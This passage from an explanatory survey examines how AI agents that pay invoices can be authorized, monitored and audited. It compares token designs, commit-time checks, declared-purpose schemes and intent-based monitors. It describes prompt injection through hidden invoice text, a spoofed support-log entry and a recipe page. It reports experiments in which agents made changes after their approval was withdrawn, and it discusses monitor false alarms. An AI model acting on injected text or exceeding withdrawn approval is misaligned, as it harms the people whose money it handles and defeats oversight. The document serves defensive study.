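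2. Before paying, CapLease changes the record to "prepared" and creates a key for this payment. If two agents try at once, only one succeeds.
3. The payment service makes the payment and returns a receipt with the same key. CapLease then changes the record to "committed".
4. If the confirmation gets lost, the agent tries again with the same key. The payment service recognises it and returns the earlier result without paying again.

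The last step works only if the payment service stores the keys it has received. Otherwise, CapLease can limit how many times it approves the payment but cannot rule out a second transfer after a crash.

With ordinary single-use tokens, all 4,036 repeated requests received a fresh token, while CapLease prevented every duplicate. In a separate comparison of 282 workflows, four other published defences stopped most or all unauthorised first actions, but all four allowed an action that had already happened to be authorised again. CapLease added 0.92 milliseconds on average. Xu and colleagues also tested an ordinary server that kept the same records without sending the agent a signed description of its authority. It performed equally well, so the protection comes from the stored records rather than the token format.

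CapLease also has to recognise when two differently worded requests mean the same payment. When Xu and colleagues added rules for each tool, the share of equivalent requests that passed as new ones fell from 13.9% to 0.9%. It also relies on accurate information about the tools. When the researchers wrongly marked tools that change something as read-only, unsafe actions got through in 97% of the security tests.

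The sub-agent's small payments fit this design less well, because no person confirms each one. The payment service could allow one payment for each invoice number, but hidden text could supply a false number. Purchase orders would again be a better basis, because the company, not the agent, creates them.

### Checking again when the payment goes through

A permission can also go out of date while the agent is working. Suppose the manager approves the screw invoice at 9:00 and the agent prepares the payment. At 9:04 the warehouse finds that the screws are faulty, and the manager withdraws the approval. The agent sends the payment at 9:05. The UCAN check passes because nobody has revoked the sub-agent's delegation, since the company still wants the sub-agent to pay other invoices.

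Bucci and colleagues call a related failure "ghost execution", in which valid credentials still authorise actions after the reason for them has gone. They argue that a system should check authority when it acts and refuse the action if it cannot complete the check, unless somebody has explicitly justified allowing it.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a precise version called commit-time authorization. The service checks the approval in the same indivisible operation that makes the change permanent, so nobody can withdraw the approval between the check and the payment. The service confirms that the exact action has a current approval, the request matches the approved action, the facts behind the approval are still true, any earlier steps are complete, and nobody has cancelled this part of the work.

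All this evidence has to belong to the same approval. Suppose the manager approves the screw invoice, and the supplier then sends a corrected version. The manager approves the correction but later withdraws that approval. The only active approval is then for the old invoice. A service that checked separately for an active approval and for an approval of the latest version would find both and make a payment that nobody currently approves.

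Deployed products have had problems of this kind. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something that the user's approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something important had changed. For example, the agent OpenClaw would run a script that the user had approved even if someone had rewritten it since. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't indicate how common the problem is elsewhere.

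Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. When the agent received no signal, four of the models each completed the task with an unauthorised change in 25 to 34 of their 36 runs. Claude Fable 5 did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider didn't block.

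Telling the agent about the change helped the stronger models a great deal. Unauthorised changes fell to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and to zero for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the smaller Gemma and Qwen models still made 10 and 15. Giving agents a tool to check the approval's status worked only when they used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 34 of 36 runs and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet 5.5 checked in 12 runs and made 22.

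When the service checked the approval just before making a change, no unauthorised change went through. This was inevitable because the service and the experiment's scoring applied the same rule. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative, because it shows that a live check can stop one action without ending the whole job. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 lost permission to publish their work to the live system in twelve runs. After the service refused, they published to a separately approved test system in eleven runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the remaining run.

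The extra software added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the authorization step, compared with a simpler checker that used the same evidence. Coordinating two services was harder. If one service holds approvals and another makes payments, the first can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that this reservation remains valid even if the manager withdraws the approval before the reservation expires. The method also protects only against changes that the policy's author included. If the policy doesn't mention faulty goods, the warehouse's discovery of them will not stop the payment unless the manager withdraws the approval.

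### What a UCAN service would have to store

The payment service already keeps the hashes of accepted invocations and the list of revocations that UCAN's revocation specification requires. The live checks would add more records, some of which would have to be up to date for every payment.

Suppose the company wants to limit its smallest bills to €1,000 a month. It could require each invocation to include the month's total, counting the new payment:

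```json
["<=", ".month_total", 1000]
```

The payment service would compare the sub-agent's figure with its own records before accepting the invocation. If the sub-agent tried to make the ten false payments, the first six would bring the total to €900. The service would refuse the seventh because it would bring the total to €1,050. The limit would stay in the signed delegation, where the coordinator could tighten it but not remove it.

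The service should keep one total for all payments of this kind from the company's account. If it kept a separate total for each agent's key, the sub-agent could delegate to a new key and start again from zero, and a separate total for each delegation would restart whenever the company issued a new one. The service also has to reserve the money before it pays. Under Schrock's draft, a payment counts as spent if nobody can tell whether it went through.

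A shared total would slow down agents that work in parallel. If two agents both read a total of €300 and each request €150, the first payment raises the total to €450, and the service refuses the second because it relies on the old total. Santos-Grueiro measured a similar effect by having groups of sixteen workers try to change the same record at once. Only one worker in each group succeeded, and the others would have had to start again with the new version. The service could avoid this by adding up the total itself, but then the monthly limit would have to be in the service's own settings instead of the signed policy.

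Provenance is harder to check at the payment service, because it doesn't receive the invoices and emails that the agent reads. The company would need its own gateway to record what the agent's tools return. UCAN allows this because an invocation can name a gateway as its audience even though the company is the subject. The gateway would check where the agent got the payee's details and then pass the request on. This check would be compulsory only if the payment service refused requests that didn't come through the gateway.

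The table shows what each check needs, and what happens if the payment service's two data centres lose contact with each other.

| Check | What the system must store | Effect of a lost connection |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly limit | Payments and reservations so far | Each data centre could spend the full €1,000 |
| One payment per approval | Each approval and whether anyone has used it | Both could make the same payment |
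| Approval still current | The latest state of each approval | One could act on a withdrawn approval |
| Source of the payee | Values the agent has read and their sources | None, if the gateway runs beside the agent |
| Trust score | Each agent's refusals and other anomalies | The two scores could differ |

The company could stay within the limit during an outage by giving each data centre €500 in advance. One might then refuse a payment while the other still had money left. Schrock's draft requires services to either share one record or describe the limit as applying to each service separately.

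Gozalishvili and colleagues required UCAN to work offline and be self-verifiable, and adding live checks gives up part of both. The signed chain would still restrict the damage during an outage. But an auditor with only the chain and the invocation could no longer confirm that a payment was within all the company's limits. For the monthly total, the auditor would have to rely on the payment service's records.

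## The case for comparing actions with a declared purpose

Suppose the screw supplier sends an invoice for €150 of screws that nobody ordered, and the sub-agent pays it. The company doesn't owe the money, so the payment is outside the sub-agent's declared purpose, but it passes every check because the amount is within the limits and the account is on the company's list.

The company could require a matching purchase order, which would stop this payment. It would then need more rules, such as one for screws that arrived broken and another for an invoice that the supplier sent twice under different numbers. The main argument for declaring a purpose is that a statement such as "pay suppliers for goods that the company ordered and received" covers all of these cases, as well as ones that nobody thought of in advance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes this argument by distinguishing whether an agent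 may do something from whether doing it is relevant to the declared task.

The proposals differ mainly in where they store the declared purpose. Some put it in the signed token, some attach a hash of the user's intent to a credential, and some give a separate monitor a description of the agent's job.

### A purpose written into the token

*The Confused Agent*, a post by the blockchain developer IXO, describes adding an intent field, `int`, to a UCAN. The delegator writes the instruction in this field in ordinary language and signs it with the rest of the token. Names in braces link the instruction to particular resources. In IXO's example, the instruction "Clean up spam in {Inbox}" goes with permission to delete files in one inbox.

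Ordinary code can check that a deletion concerns the right inbox, as a UCAN policy already can, but deciding whether a message is spam takes judgement. IXO therefore uses a "semantic security check" that compares the requested action with the signed instruction and blocks an attempt to empty the whole inbox. After the work is done, another program compares the result with the instruction and raises or lowers the agent's confidence score. IXO concedes that this adds delay and that independent verifiers may disagree about difficult cases. The post includes no test results.

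The furniture company could write "Pay {Supplier} for goods received under {PurchaseOrder}" and link {Supplier} to an account and {PurchaseOrder} to an order. The check would then depend on whether the judging program had access to the warehouse's delivery records.

The `int` field is IXO's own extension. The only field in the core UCAN specification that could hold a purpose is `meta`, which verifiers ignore, so another company's verifier would have no rule for checking `int`. Even the sample UCAN in IXO's *Agent Evaluations*, a guide for developers, omits `int` and relies on lists of permitted actions and tools.

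*DelegateGuard* (2026) avoids the need for judgement by treating purpose as a label. Each capability has a granted purpose, and each proposed action has its own purpose, which must fall within the granted one. For example, "pay a screw invoice" might fall within "pay supplier invoices". The monitor also checks who holds the capability, the operation, the kinds of data involved, where the data is going, and whether every earlier grant is still active. These checks are quick and give the same answer for the same inputs. But the payment for the unordered screws would also have the label "pay a screw invoice", so it would pass. AGENTCAP's list of permitted intents has the same weakness.

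### Tying a credential to an instruction

Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, proposes a credential that contains a hash of the instruction a person originally gave:

att_intent = SHA-256(instruction)

The hash of the original instruction stays the same each time one agent delegates to another, while the permissions can only shrink. An auditor who has that instruction can compute its hash and confirm that a credential descends from it. Someone with only the credential learns nothing about the purpose, because nobody can turn a hash back into text.

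This would expose a coordinator that passed altered instructions to the sub-agent as the finance manager's own, but not the payment for the unordered screws. ACAP's verification procedure covers the signature, expiry date, chain of token identifiers and revocation, and services must also check the permissions, but no step compares the action with the instruction. If the manager wrote "Pay the screw and sandpaper suppliers what we owe them", the credential used for the mistaken payment has the correct hash. Yakung acknowledges that a compromised agent can still misuse a valid credential, and expects the hash to help people detect misuse afterwards. The draft is from March 2026, and that version expired in September.

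Jake Miller (2026), in *Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)*, a draft from April, requires the instruction to be a structured object. A program can't easily compare free text with a request, and filling in fields forces people to settle ambiguities before they sign. In ZTIP's format, the furniture company's instruction might look like this:

```json
{
  "action": "pay_invoice",
  "scope": {
    "actions": ["write"],
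    "tools": ["payment.create"]
  },
  "target": "January bills for screws and sandpaper",
  "constraints": { "amount_max_eur": 200 }
}
```

The person who starts the task signs this object. The agent's token then contains a hash of it and a copy of the scope, which later delegations may narrow. Before each operation, the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that the tool, the action and any classes of data are within the scope. Suppose an agent's task is to summarise emails, and hidden text instructs it to send one. The verifier rejects the operation because the tool for sending email is not in the scope, even if the token's other permissions would allow the agent to send email.

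ZTIP's check adds a second, narrower scope for a particular task. This helps when an agent has broad standing permissions, but not with the screws, because the agent used the right tool for the right kind of action. The `target` field comes closest to stating a purpose, but it is a description for people and the check doesn't use it. Under ZTIP's rules, a verifier that doesn't recognise the limit under `constraints` ignores it, unless local policy requires verifiers to understand every constraint.

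Jake Miller acknowledges other gaps. If a service misclassifies a write operation as read-only, the check passes and the agent makes the change. The protection also depends entirely on the person having signed what they meant. Because every verifier in the chain needs to see the signed object, some businesses may decide that their instructions are too confidential for this method.

A related IETF draft, *Intent Provenance Protocol* (2026), attaches a signed record of a person's intent to every action. Sato's draft, *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, instead has the agent declare its reasons before each step, so that people can review them later.

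### What a signature proves about purpose

Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that a key's holder signed something and proving that a person intended a particular result. Cryptography does the first reliably, but the second is an unsolved problem, and they argue that more cryptography cannot solve it. Either a person has to approve important actions, or somebody has to prove formally that the action falls within the original instruction. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) similarly objects that an authorization check has only an estimate of the user's intent.

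The table compares what each design establishes and how it would treat the payment for the unordered screws.

| Design | What a successful check shows | Payment for the unordered screws |
|---|---|---|
| IXO's `int` field | The delegator signed these words, and a program judged that the action fits them | Depends on the judgement and the records available |
| DelegateGuard | The action's label falls within the granted purpose | Accepted if labelled as a supplier payment |
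| ACAP | The credential descends from a particular instruction | Accepted |
| ZTIP | The tool, action and data are within the signed scope | Accepted |
| Monitor with a profile | A model judged that the behaviour fits the agent's job | Depends on the judgement and the records available |

Signing is still useful, because an attacker who could rewrite the purpose could make any payment appear to serve it. The purpose also needs to come from someone other than the agent. In *Bounded Agents*, whoever starts a session first declares the task, including the resources and actions it requires and anything that is forbidden. This declaration can narrow the existing permissions but never add to them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) keeps a certificate of the intent on the server. Before each tool call, the server checks the ordinary permissions, estimates what the call will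 do, and refuses the call if the estimated effect is inconsistent with the certificate.

Refusing every doubtful action would block legitimate work if the judgement is often wrong. Bounded Agents therefore lets the person who starts the session choose between refusing an irrelevant action, allowing it with extra logging, and allowing it with only a note in the record. The agent cannot change this setting. The furniture company might choose extra logging for its smallest bills and refusal for everything else.

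### A profile of the agent's job

The most detailed proposal for judging actions by their purpose comes from four researchers at Microsoft. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, build what they call an Intent Profile from three sources. Organisational intent, O, covers company policies and legal obligations. Role intent, R, covers the responsibilities of the agent's position, and developer intent, D, covers its instructions, tools and expected ways of working. If the sources conflict, they take precedence in this order:

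O ≻ R ≻ D

A lower source can fill in details that a higher one leaves open, but cannot permit what a higher one forbids. Suppose the furniture company's policy is to pay only after delivery, and the developer told the agent to pay overdue reminders the same day. The agent should not pay a reminder for screws that haven't been delivered. If the policy doesn't cover which of two overdue bills to pay first, the agent can follow the developer's instructions.

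A language model turns these sources into a profile with five parts: the agent's mission, the tasks it may perform, the conditions on its tools, the limits on its data, and what it must refuse or refer to a person. The monitor checks the current user's request against this profile. The request is not used to build the profile, because the user may be mistaken or malicious.

Copty and colleagues then define intent drift. Let aₜ be what the agent does at step t, hₜ the context at that point, and P the profile. C(aₜ, hₜ, P) is 1 if the behaviour is consistent with the profile and 0 if it isn't. A series of steps, τ, shows drift if at least one of them is inconsistent:

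Drift(τ, P) ⇔ ∃t: C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 0

Under this definition, hidden text in an invoice causes drift only if the agent acts on it. If the text leads the agent to pay the same bill twice, the second payment is drift even though the token permits it. Copty and colleagues therefore call their standard stricter than capability authorization. A UCAN verifier can determine exactly whether a token permits an action, but nobody can calculate C exactly, so a language model has to estimate it. The experiments test how well it does so.

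### Recognising requests outside the agent's job

The first experiment sorts requests into four classes. The examples here are for the invoice agent.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fits the profile | Pay January's sandpaper bill |
| Out-of-Scope | Doesn't fit, but involves no deliberate misuse | Book a hotel for a trade fair |
| Abusive | Deliberately uses the agent for something else, without attacking security | Write a student's essay under the pretence of summarising an invoice |
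| Malicious | Has an explicit attack as its aim | Pay an attacker's account, in hidden text |

In this experiment, an action is Out-of-Scope if it falls outside the agent's job, whether or not a token covers it. A request to pay €201 for screws that the company needs is Benign, although the payment service must refuse it because it exceeds the coordinator's €200 limit. A request to pay the sandpaper supplier €180 for materials for an employee's boat is Out-of-Scope, although the delegation chain permits the payment.

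To build the test, ordinary code first chose the agent, the action, the correct label and the difficulty of each sample. GPT-5.4 then wrote the company policies, agent instructions and conversation to match. The label therefore did not depend on the model that wrote the text. Automatic checks and a second model rejected 113 of the 1,000 samples, leaving 887 across 35 agents. The researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found that 98% had the right label.

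They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the Out-of-Scope class, precision is the share of samples with that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of samples deserving it that receive it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average over the four classes, so each class counts equally. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did all the classifying, with different information about the agent each time:

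| Information given to the classifier | Macro-F1 | F1 for Out-of-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| The request and its context only | 43% | 2% |
| Also the original policies and agent configuration | 45% | 8% |
| The request, its context and the Intent Profile | 79% | 76% |

The original documents helped very little, even though the profile was drawn from them. Without the profile, the classifier usually mistook Out-of-Scope requests for Benign ones. Repeatedly resampling the agents gives a 95% confidence interval of 29.5 to 39 points for the 34-point improvement, so a few unusual agents don't explain it. With the profile, the classifier's recall on Abusive samples fell by 15.9 percentage points, but its F1 for that class still rose because it wrongly applied the label much less often.

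This is good evidence that a model judges requests better when it has a structured description of the agent's job. It is weaker evidence about real companies, because the test's policies were short summaries written by a model, whereas a real company's rules are scattered over many documents. The test's labels also came from a structured description of what each agent may do, which probably favours a classifier that receives something similar. Copty and colleagues compared profiles with raw documents, but didn't test which of the three sources or five parts made the difference.

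### Detecting attacks that succeeded

Copty and colleagues used AgentDojo for their second experiment, in which an agent running on GPT-4o produced 10,536 usable runs. The attack succeeded in 2,480 runs and failed in 7,959, and the other 97 had no attack. Monitors, also running on GPT-4o, then scored each complete run for how likely it was that the agent had carried out an attack.

The main comparison was with AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall. Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* describes AlignmentCheck as an auditor that inspects an agent's reasoning for prompt injection and misaligned goals. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, who built LlamaFirewall, report that Meta uses it in production. AlignmentCheck compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request, not with a lasting profile of the agent's job. If an employee asked the invoice agent to pay for the boat materials,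 the payment would match the request but not the profile.

The researchers' main measure was AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen successful attack a higher score than a randomly chosen run without one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. Precision and recall depend on the score at which the monitor raises an alert, which was 0.5 in this study.

| Monitor | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
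|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| Run and agent configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Run and Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |

The profile again did better than the raw configuration, this time on a test that its creators didn't design. At the 0.5 threshold, the profile-based monitor caught slightly more attacks than AlignmentCheck, but about a quarter of its alerts were false, compared with 4% of AlignmentCheck's. Over the whole set of runs, these percentages imply roughly 735 false alarms for the profile and 97 for AlignmentCheck.

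The AUROC figures also seem to understate how well AlignmentCheck works. It normally gives a yes-or-no answer, but Copty and colleagues modified it to produce a score. If its alerts at the 0.5 threshold are treated as yes-or-no answers, the precision and recall in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.95, the same as the profile's. The profile's lead in AUROC therefore appears to come from the scores the modified version assigned, and it is not strong evidence that checking actions against a profile detects attacks better than checking them against the user's request. AgentDojo's users never ask for anything improper, so it doesn't test the situation where a profile should help most.

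False alarms would matter a great deal to the furniture company, since nearly all its invoices are legitimate. The profile-based monitor wrongly flagged about 9% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. If ten out of 1,000 payments were bad, that rate would produce about 90 false alarms alongside nine correct ones. The real rate might well be lower, because most of those runs contained a failed attack and probably looked more suspicious than an ordinary invoice. The experiment included only 97 attack-free runs, which is too few to settle this. Raising the threshold would also reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more attacks.

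### The cost to legitimate requests

A company can also use a profile before the agent acts. Copty and colleagues tested input alignment in their third experiment. This method rewrites requests, earlier messages and tool results to fit the profile, or blocks them if nothing acceptable remains. They compared it with DataFilter, which removes injected instructions without using a profile. They defined success as completing a Benign request or fully refusing any other kind.

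| Protection | Average over the classes | Benign | Out-of-Scope | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 97% | 49% | 44% |
| DataFilter | 78% | 90% | 67% | 66% |
| Alignment with the profile | 85% | 91% | 85% | 66% |

The profile did better than DataFilter at refusing requests outside the agent's job, but made no difference for Malicious ones. With the profile, six more of every hundred legitimate requests failed than with no protection. Adding the profile to the agent's own instructions caused fewer of these failures. This approach completed 94% of Benign requests and averaged 83%, only two points better than the best alternative without a profile. In both tests, one model simulated the agent's response and another judged it, so no agent used a tool. The judge was right in 95 of the 100 cases that people reviewed.

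Cost could also be a problem, because running a large model on every action is expensive. Copty and colleagues suggest creating the profile once with a large model and using a smaller one for the daily checks, but they haven't yet measured how much this would reduce accuracy.

### Working out the limits of a single request

A profile describes a job that may last for months. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, work out what a single request authorises, in order to investigate an attack afterwards. Their system starts from an action that somebody has found suspicious and proceeds as follows:

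1. Find the user's request that led up to the action, and set aside the rest of the log.
2. Use the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which results led to which later tool calls.
3. Divide the request into tasks, and list the operations, targets and conditions that each task allows.
4. Compare every tool call with these tasks. A call is misaligned if no task allows its action, target and details together.
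5. Follow the misaligned calls back to where they began. If that was outside content, such as an email, report it as the source of the attack.

Step 3 is difficult because people leave out most of what a task involves. Someone who asks an agent to send a report doesn't mention finding and opening the file first. AgentTracer therefore has a library of rules that specify what may come before each of 11 kinds of operation, what may follow if it fails, and what needs checking.

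In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the furniture company's problem, a user asks an agent to "pay the bill in bill.txt". The agent may take the payee and the amount from the file, but not new tasks. An instruction in the bill to repeat last month's payment would be a new task, so AgentTracer should mark the repeat payment as misaligned. A false account number is harder to catch, because the user has allowed the agent to take the payee from the file. AGENTCAP's check on where a payee's details came from would be a better defence against that.

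Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks from AgentDyn and InjecAgent, hidden in logs with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. For 94.17% of the attacks, it found the exact log entry where the attack entered. On average, 93.56% of the calls it attributed to an attack were part of that attack. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it located the entry point of 94, while the best of seven alternatives located 76. The researchers had to rebuild some of the alternatives from published descriptions, which may have made those alternatives perform worse.

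Yao and colleagues also tested replacing the explicit list of authorised tasks with a language model's direct judgement of whether each call fitted the user's request. Accuracy in locating the entry point fell from 91% to 64%. This agrees with the Microsoft finding that models do much better with a structured statement of purpose than with the original text.

The evaluation also covered 100 logs that contained no attack. Of the 394 steps that AgentTracer could evaluate, it marked 38 as misaligned. On review, 25 of these were real departures from the user's request, which shows that agents can go off purpose without anyone attacking them. The other 13 were false alarms, or 3.52% of the 369 legitimate steps.

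AgentTracer relies on a record of the agent's reasoning as well as its tool calls, and works less well without one. It doesn't block anything and can begin only after someone notices a suspicious action. In the case of the unordered screws, someone at the company would first have to notice that the €150 was missing.

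## Whether a declared purpose can be trusted as a baseline

Given a statement that the sub-agent should pay only for goods the company ordered and received, a monitor could stop the payment for the unordered screws. This works only if the statement is right and the monitor can determine which actions it covers. There are good reasons to doubt both, and an action that serves the stated purpose can still do harm.

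### Who writes the declaration

The agent is the most convenient source of a declared purpose because it can give a reason with each request, and nobody has to write one in advance. But hidden text that changes what an agent does can also change the reason it gives. If hidden text in an invoice misleads the sub-agent into treating last month's screw bill as unpaid, the sub-agent will label the second payment "pay supplier invoice", just as it labelled the first.

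Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a help-desk agent investigating why a user, Bob, cannot log in. The support log contains an entry from a spoofed address claiming that Bob is an administrator and needs extra rights to test the login. The agent then changes its plan: it will give Bob those rights and check that he can log in. Making Bob an administrator fits the new plan, but nobody with authority approved that plan. Siu and colleagues conclude that a match between an action and the agent's current objective has no security value unless the objective itself is authorised.

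For the same reason, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not trust the intent that an agent declares to AGENTCAP. AGENTCAP only checks the declared intent against a list of approved labels, and an agent that pays an attacker can truthfully use the label `pay_bill`.

The label is still worth recording, although recording it does not show that it is true. AGENTCAP writes it into the signed token, so an agent cannot obtain a token for one purpose and use it for another. If an agent tries one label after another, the log contains a series of refusals. If a payment turns out to be wrong, an investigator can compare it with the reason the agent gave at the time.

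In a UCAN, a purpose could go in the `meta` field, which carries no authority under UCAN's delegation specification. The delegator signs this field in a delegation. UCAN's invocation specification also allows the field in an invocation, where the agent signs it. Gozalishvili and colleagues also require the contents to be externally verifiable, like text that produces a known hash. Nobody can verify in this way that the company meant the sub-agent to pay only for goods received, so on a strict reading, a purpose may not belong in the field.

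Ignoring the field seems sensible for invocations. If verifiers gave weight to an agent's explanation, a manipulated agent could argue its way past the limits in its token. The company could instead make the purpose an argument of the payment command and add this condition to its policy:

```json
["==", ".purpose", "pay-supplier-invoice"]
```

Every verifier would then enforce the condition. But the agent fills in the argument, so meeting the condition would show only that the agent had used the approved label, as with AGENTCAP.

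A purpose that the company writes and signs, as with IXO's `int` field, is better evidence, but the company can still get it wrong. If the finance manager writes "Pay all invoices from the screw supplier" and forgets that the company withholds payment for faulty goods, the monitor will approve payments the company doesn't owe. The statement may also leave out credit notes or name a supplier the company no longer uses. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge a similar limit in AGENTCAP, which cannot correct a policy that allows too much or trusts the wrong source.

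The person who declares the purpose also needs the authority to do so. An employee with a valid login could declare that the agent's task is to buy materials for a boat, and every such purchase would then match the declared purpose. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation because the employee had no right to set that objective.

The best reply to these objections is that people can review a purpose only if it is written down. The company could require the finance manager to sign the written purpose and have it expire with the delegation, so each renewal would be a chance to correct it. This would catch some errors and omissions, but only if somebody read the text carefully each time.

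### What "handle supplier invoices" covers

Suppose the company declares the agent's purpose as "Handle supplier invoices", and an invoice arrives without an account number. The agent uses its telephone service to call the supplier and ask for the number. It's unclear whether the declared purpose covers the call. One careful judge might allow it because the agent can't pay the invoice without the number. Another might object that the company gave the agent a job handling documents and never asked it to speak to outsiders on the company's behalf.

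Siu and colleagues distinguish between refining a task, where the agent finds further steps that serve the same objective, and drifting to a different objective. The table shows how they classify several cases.

| Task | What the agent does | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fix an authentication bug | Updates a related security library | Refinement |
| Fix an authentication bug | Optimises unrelated database queries | Drift |
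| Find out why a user cannot log in | Looks up settings on the user's account | Legitimate expansion |
| Find out why a user cannot log in | Changes the password rules for other users | Unauthorised new objective |
| Find a recipe and order the ingredients | Adds a skillet to the shopping cart because the recipe recommends a brand of pan | Drift |
| Order groceries within a weekly budget | Orders an expensive blender that the budget doesn't cover | One wrong action, with the objective unchanged |

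By this standard, a call to ask for a missing account number is probably refinement, and a call to negotiate a lower price for screws is probably drift. But the answer depends on how broadly the judge describes the objective. "Handle supplier invoices" could mean paying this invoice, which would make negotiating a new task, or settling the company's debts on good terms, which would make negotiating a way of doing the job.

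The two shopping cases show how difficult the line is to draw. The skillet case comes from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), and the blender case from *Position*, a later paper by nearly the same team. In both, an agent that should be buying food chooses kitchen equipment instead. The cases differ in that the first agent browsed cookware before choosing the skillet and the second broke an explicit budget, but the opposite classification of either would be easy to defend.

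Both purchases are violations under either classification, so a monitor that only raises alarms could ignore the distinction. It matters more for deciding how to respond. The shop could refuse a single wrong order and let the agent carry on, but if the agent has adopted a new objective, its next purchases are likely to be wrong too, and somebody should stop it.

*Position* accepts that telling the two apart requires inferring what the agent is trying to do. Siu and colleagues consider this tractable because researchers already study how to infer plans from behaviour. Their earlier paper, however, calls it an open problem to judge accurately whether a series of actions serves an objective.

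The company can reduce the vagueness by adding examples. It could state that the agent may call a supplier's listed number to ask for missing details but may not discuss prices. The Microsoft experiments support this approach, since a structured profile of the agent's job helped the classifier far more than the original documents did. A purpose that is vague at the edges can still be useful. Booking a hotel is not handling supplier invoices on any reasonable interpretation, so a monitor could catch that, and it could refer less clear cases, such as the telephone call, to a person. Siu and colleagues point out that a system can flag an agent that expands its task without blocking the agent.

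### Harmful matches and harmless mismatches

An action can match a clear purpose and still be unsafe. In the cooking example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, the user asks for the ingredients for tonight's dinner. The recipe's web page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876", and the agent does so. Paying is a necessary part of buying dinner, so the action matches the purpose. Siu and colleagues still call it a security violation, because the website had no right to choose how the user pays.

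Their formal definition doesn't seem to support this conclusion. It allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's objective. Without some such exception, an agent could not follow a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F. But they also say that paying with the chosen method serves the objective, so their definition would accept the payment that their discussion rejects, unless the payment broke one of the other rules.

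The furniture company would face the same problem if it accepted an instruction from an invoice because the payment matched the declared purpose. An invoice is a reasonable source for its own number and date, but not for the account, however well the payment fits the purpose. A declared purpose therefore doesn't replace a provenance check like AGENTCAP's.

A mismatch can also mislead, because an action that looks suspicious may be legitimate. For *Position*, one author went through all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a test for agents that use websites, and found for each task an ordinary situation in which a user might want the same action. An order to move $30,000 in sums below $10,000 looks like an attempt to avoid attention, but it could be a deposit on a house from an account with a daily transfer limit. Changing the recipient of a recurring payment could mean that a landlord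 has new billing arrangements.

The exercise is good evidence that it is often impossible to tell from an action alone whether it is an attack. It doesn't show how common the innocent versions are, because one person invented the situations to make this point. It supports having a declared purpose, since a monitor needs some context to distinguish the house deposit from a theft. But if that context leaves out the house, the deposit looks like a theft.

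A mismatch may therefore come from an attack, an outdated purpose, or an error by the agent or the monitor. If the sub-agent pays a January invoice that arrived late, but its declared purpose mentions only February, the company should probably correct the purpose. The company should check the payment when the monitor raises an alarm, but it would need more evidence before blaming the agent or the supplier.

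### Checking an agent before it runs

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is impossible in general to establish that an agent will keep to its purpose before giving it any authority, although doing so would be preferable. The paper presents a design for an operating system for AI agents, mostly by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest, a structured declaration of the documents, websites, tools and outputs it needs. The system then builds an environment that contains only the functions in the manifest, so an agent that didn't declare network access has no function for using the network.

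The manifest may still misrepresent the agent's purpose. In one of the paper's examples, an agent claims to analyse data but contains code that scans the network. Zhao and colleagues argue that no analysis of the code can rule this out for every program, because the question is a variant of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

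Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever make a forbidden payment. Given any program P that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs P and then makes one forbidden payment. The new program violates its purpose exactly when P stops. The checker could therefore determine, for any P, whether it stops, which Turing proved impossible.

This result rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right about simple programs and reject any it can't analyse. Turing's proof would also no longer apply to the invoice agent if the company made the agent stop after a hundred steps. The agent would still be hard to check in practice, because its actions depend on how a language model responds to future invoices, and nobody can test it on every possible invoice.

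AgenticOS responds with four layers of protection:

1. High-risk agents have to use a restricted programming language that contains only the operations in their manifest.
2. If an agent uses a general-purpose language, the system analyses its code and rejects any call it doesn't recognise.
3. Once an agent is running, the system monitors it, limits its resources and audits its output.
4. Actions with effects outside the system need approval from a person or a policy.

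Zhao and colleagues aim to make it hard for an agent to turn an undeclared intent into a real effect, and they don't claim that these layers reveal its true intent. The first two layers would work well against the network scanner, which needs functions that a data-analysis manifest wouldn't include. Only monitoring or approval could stop the payment for the unordered screws, because the sub-agent needs the payment function for its legitimate work.

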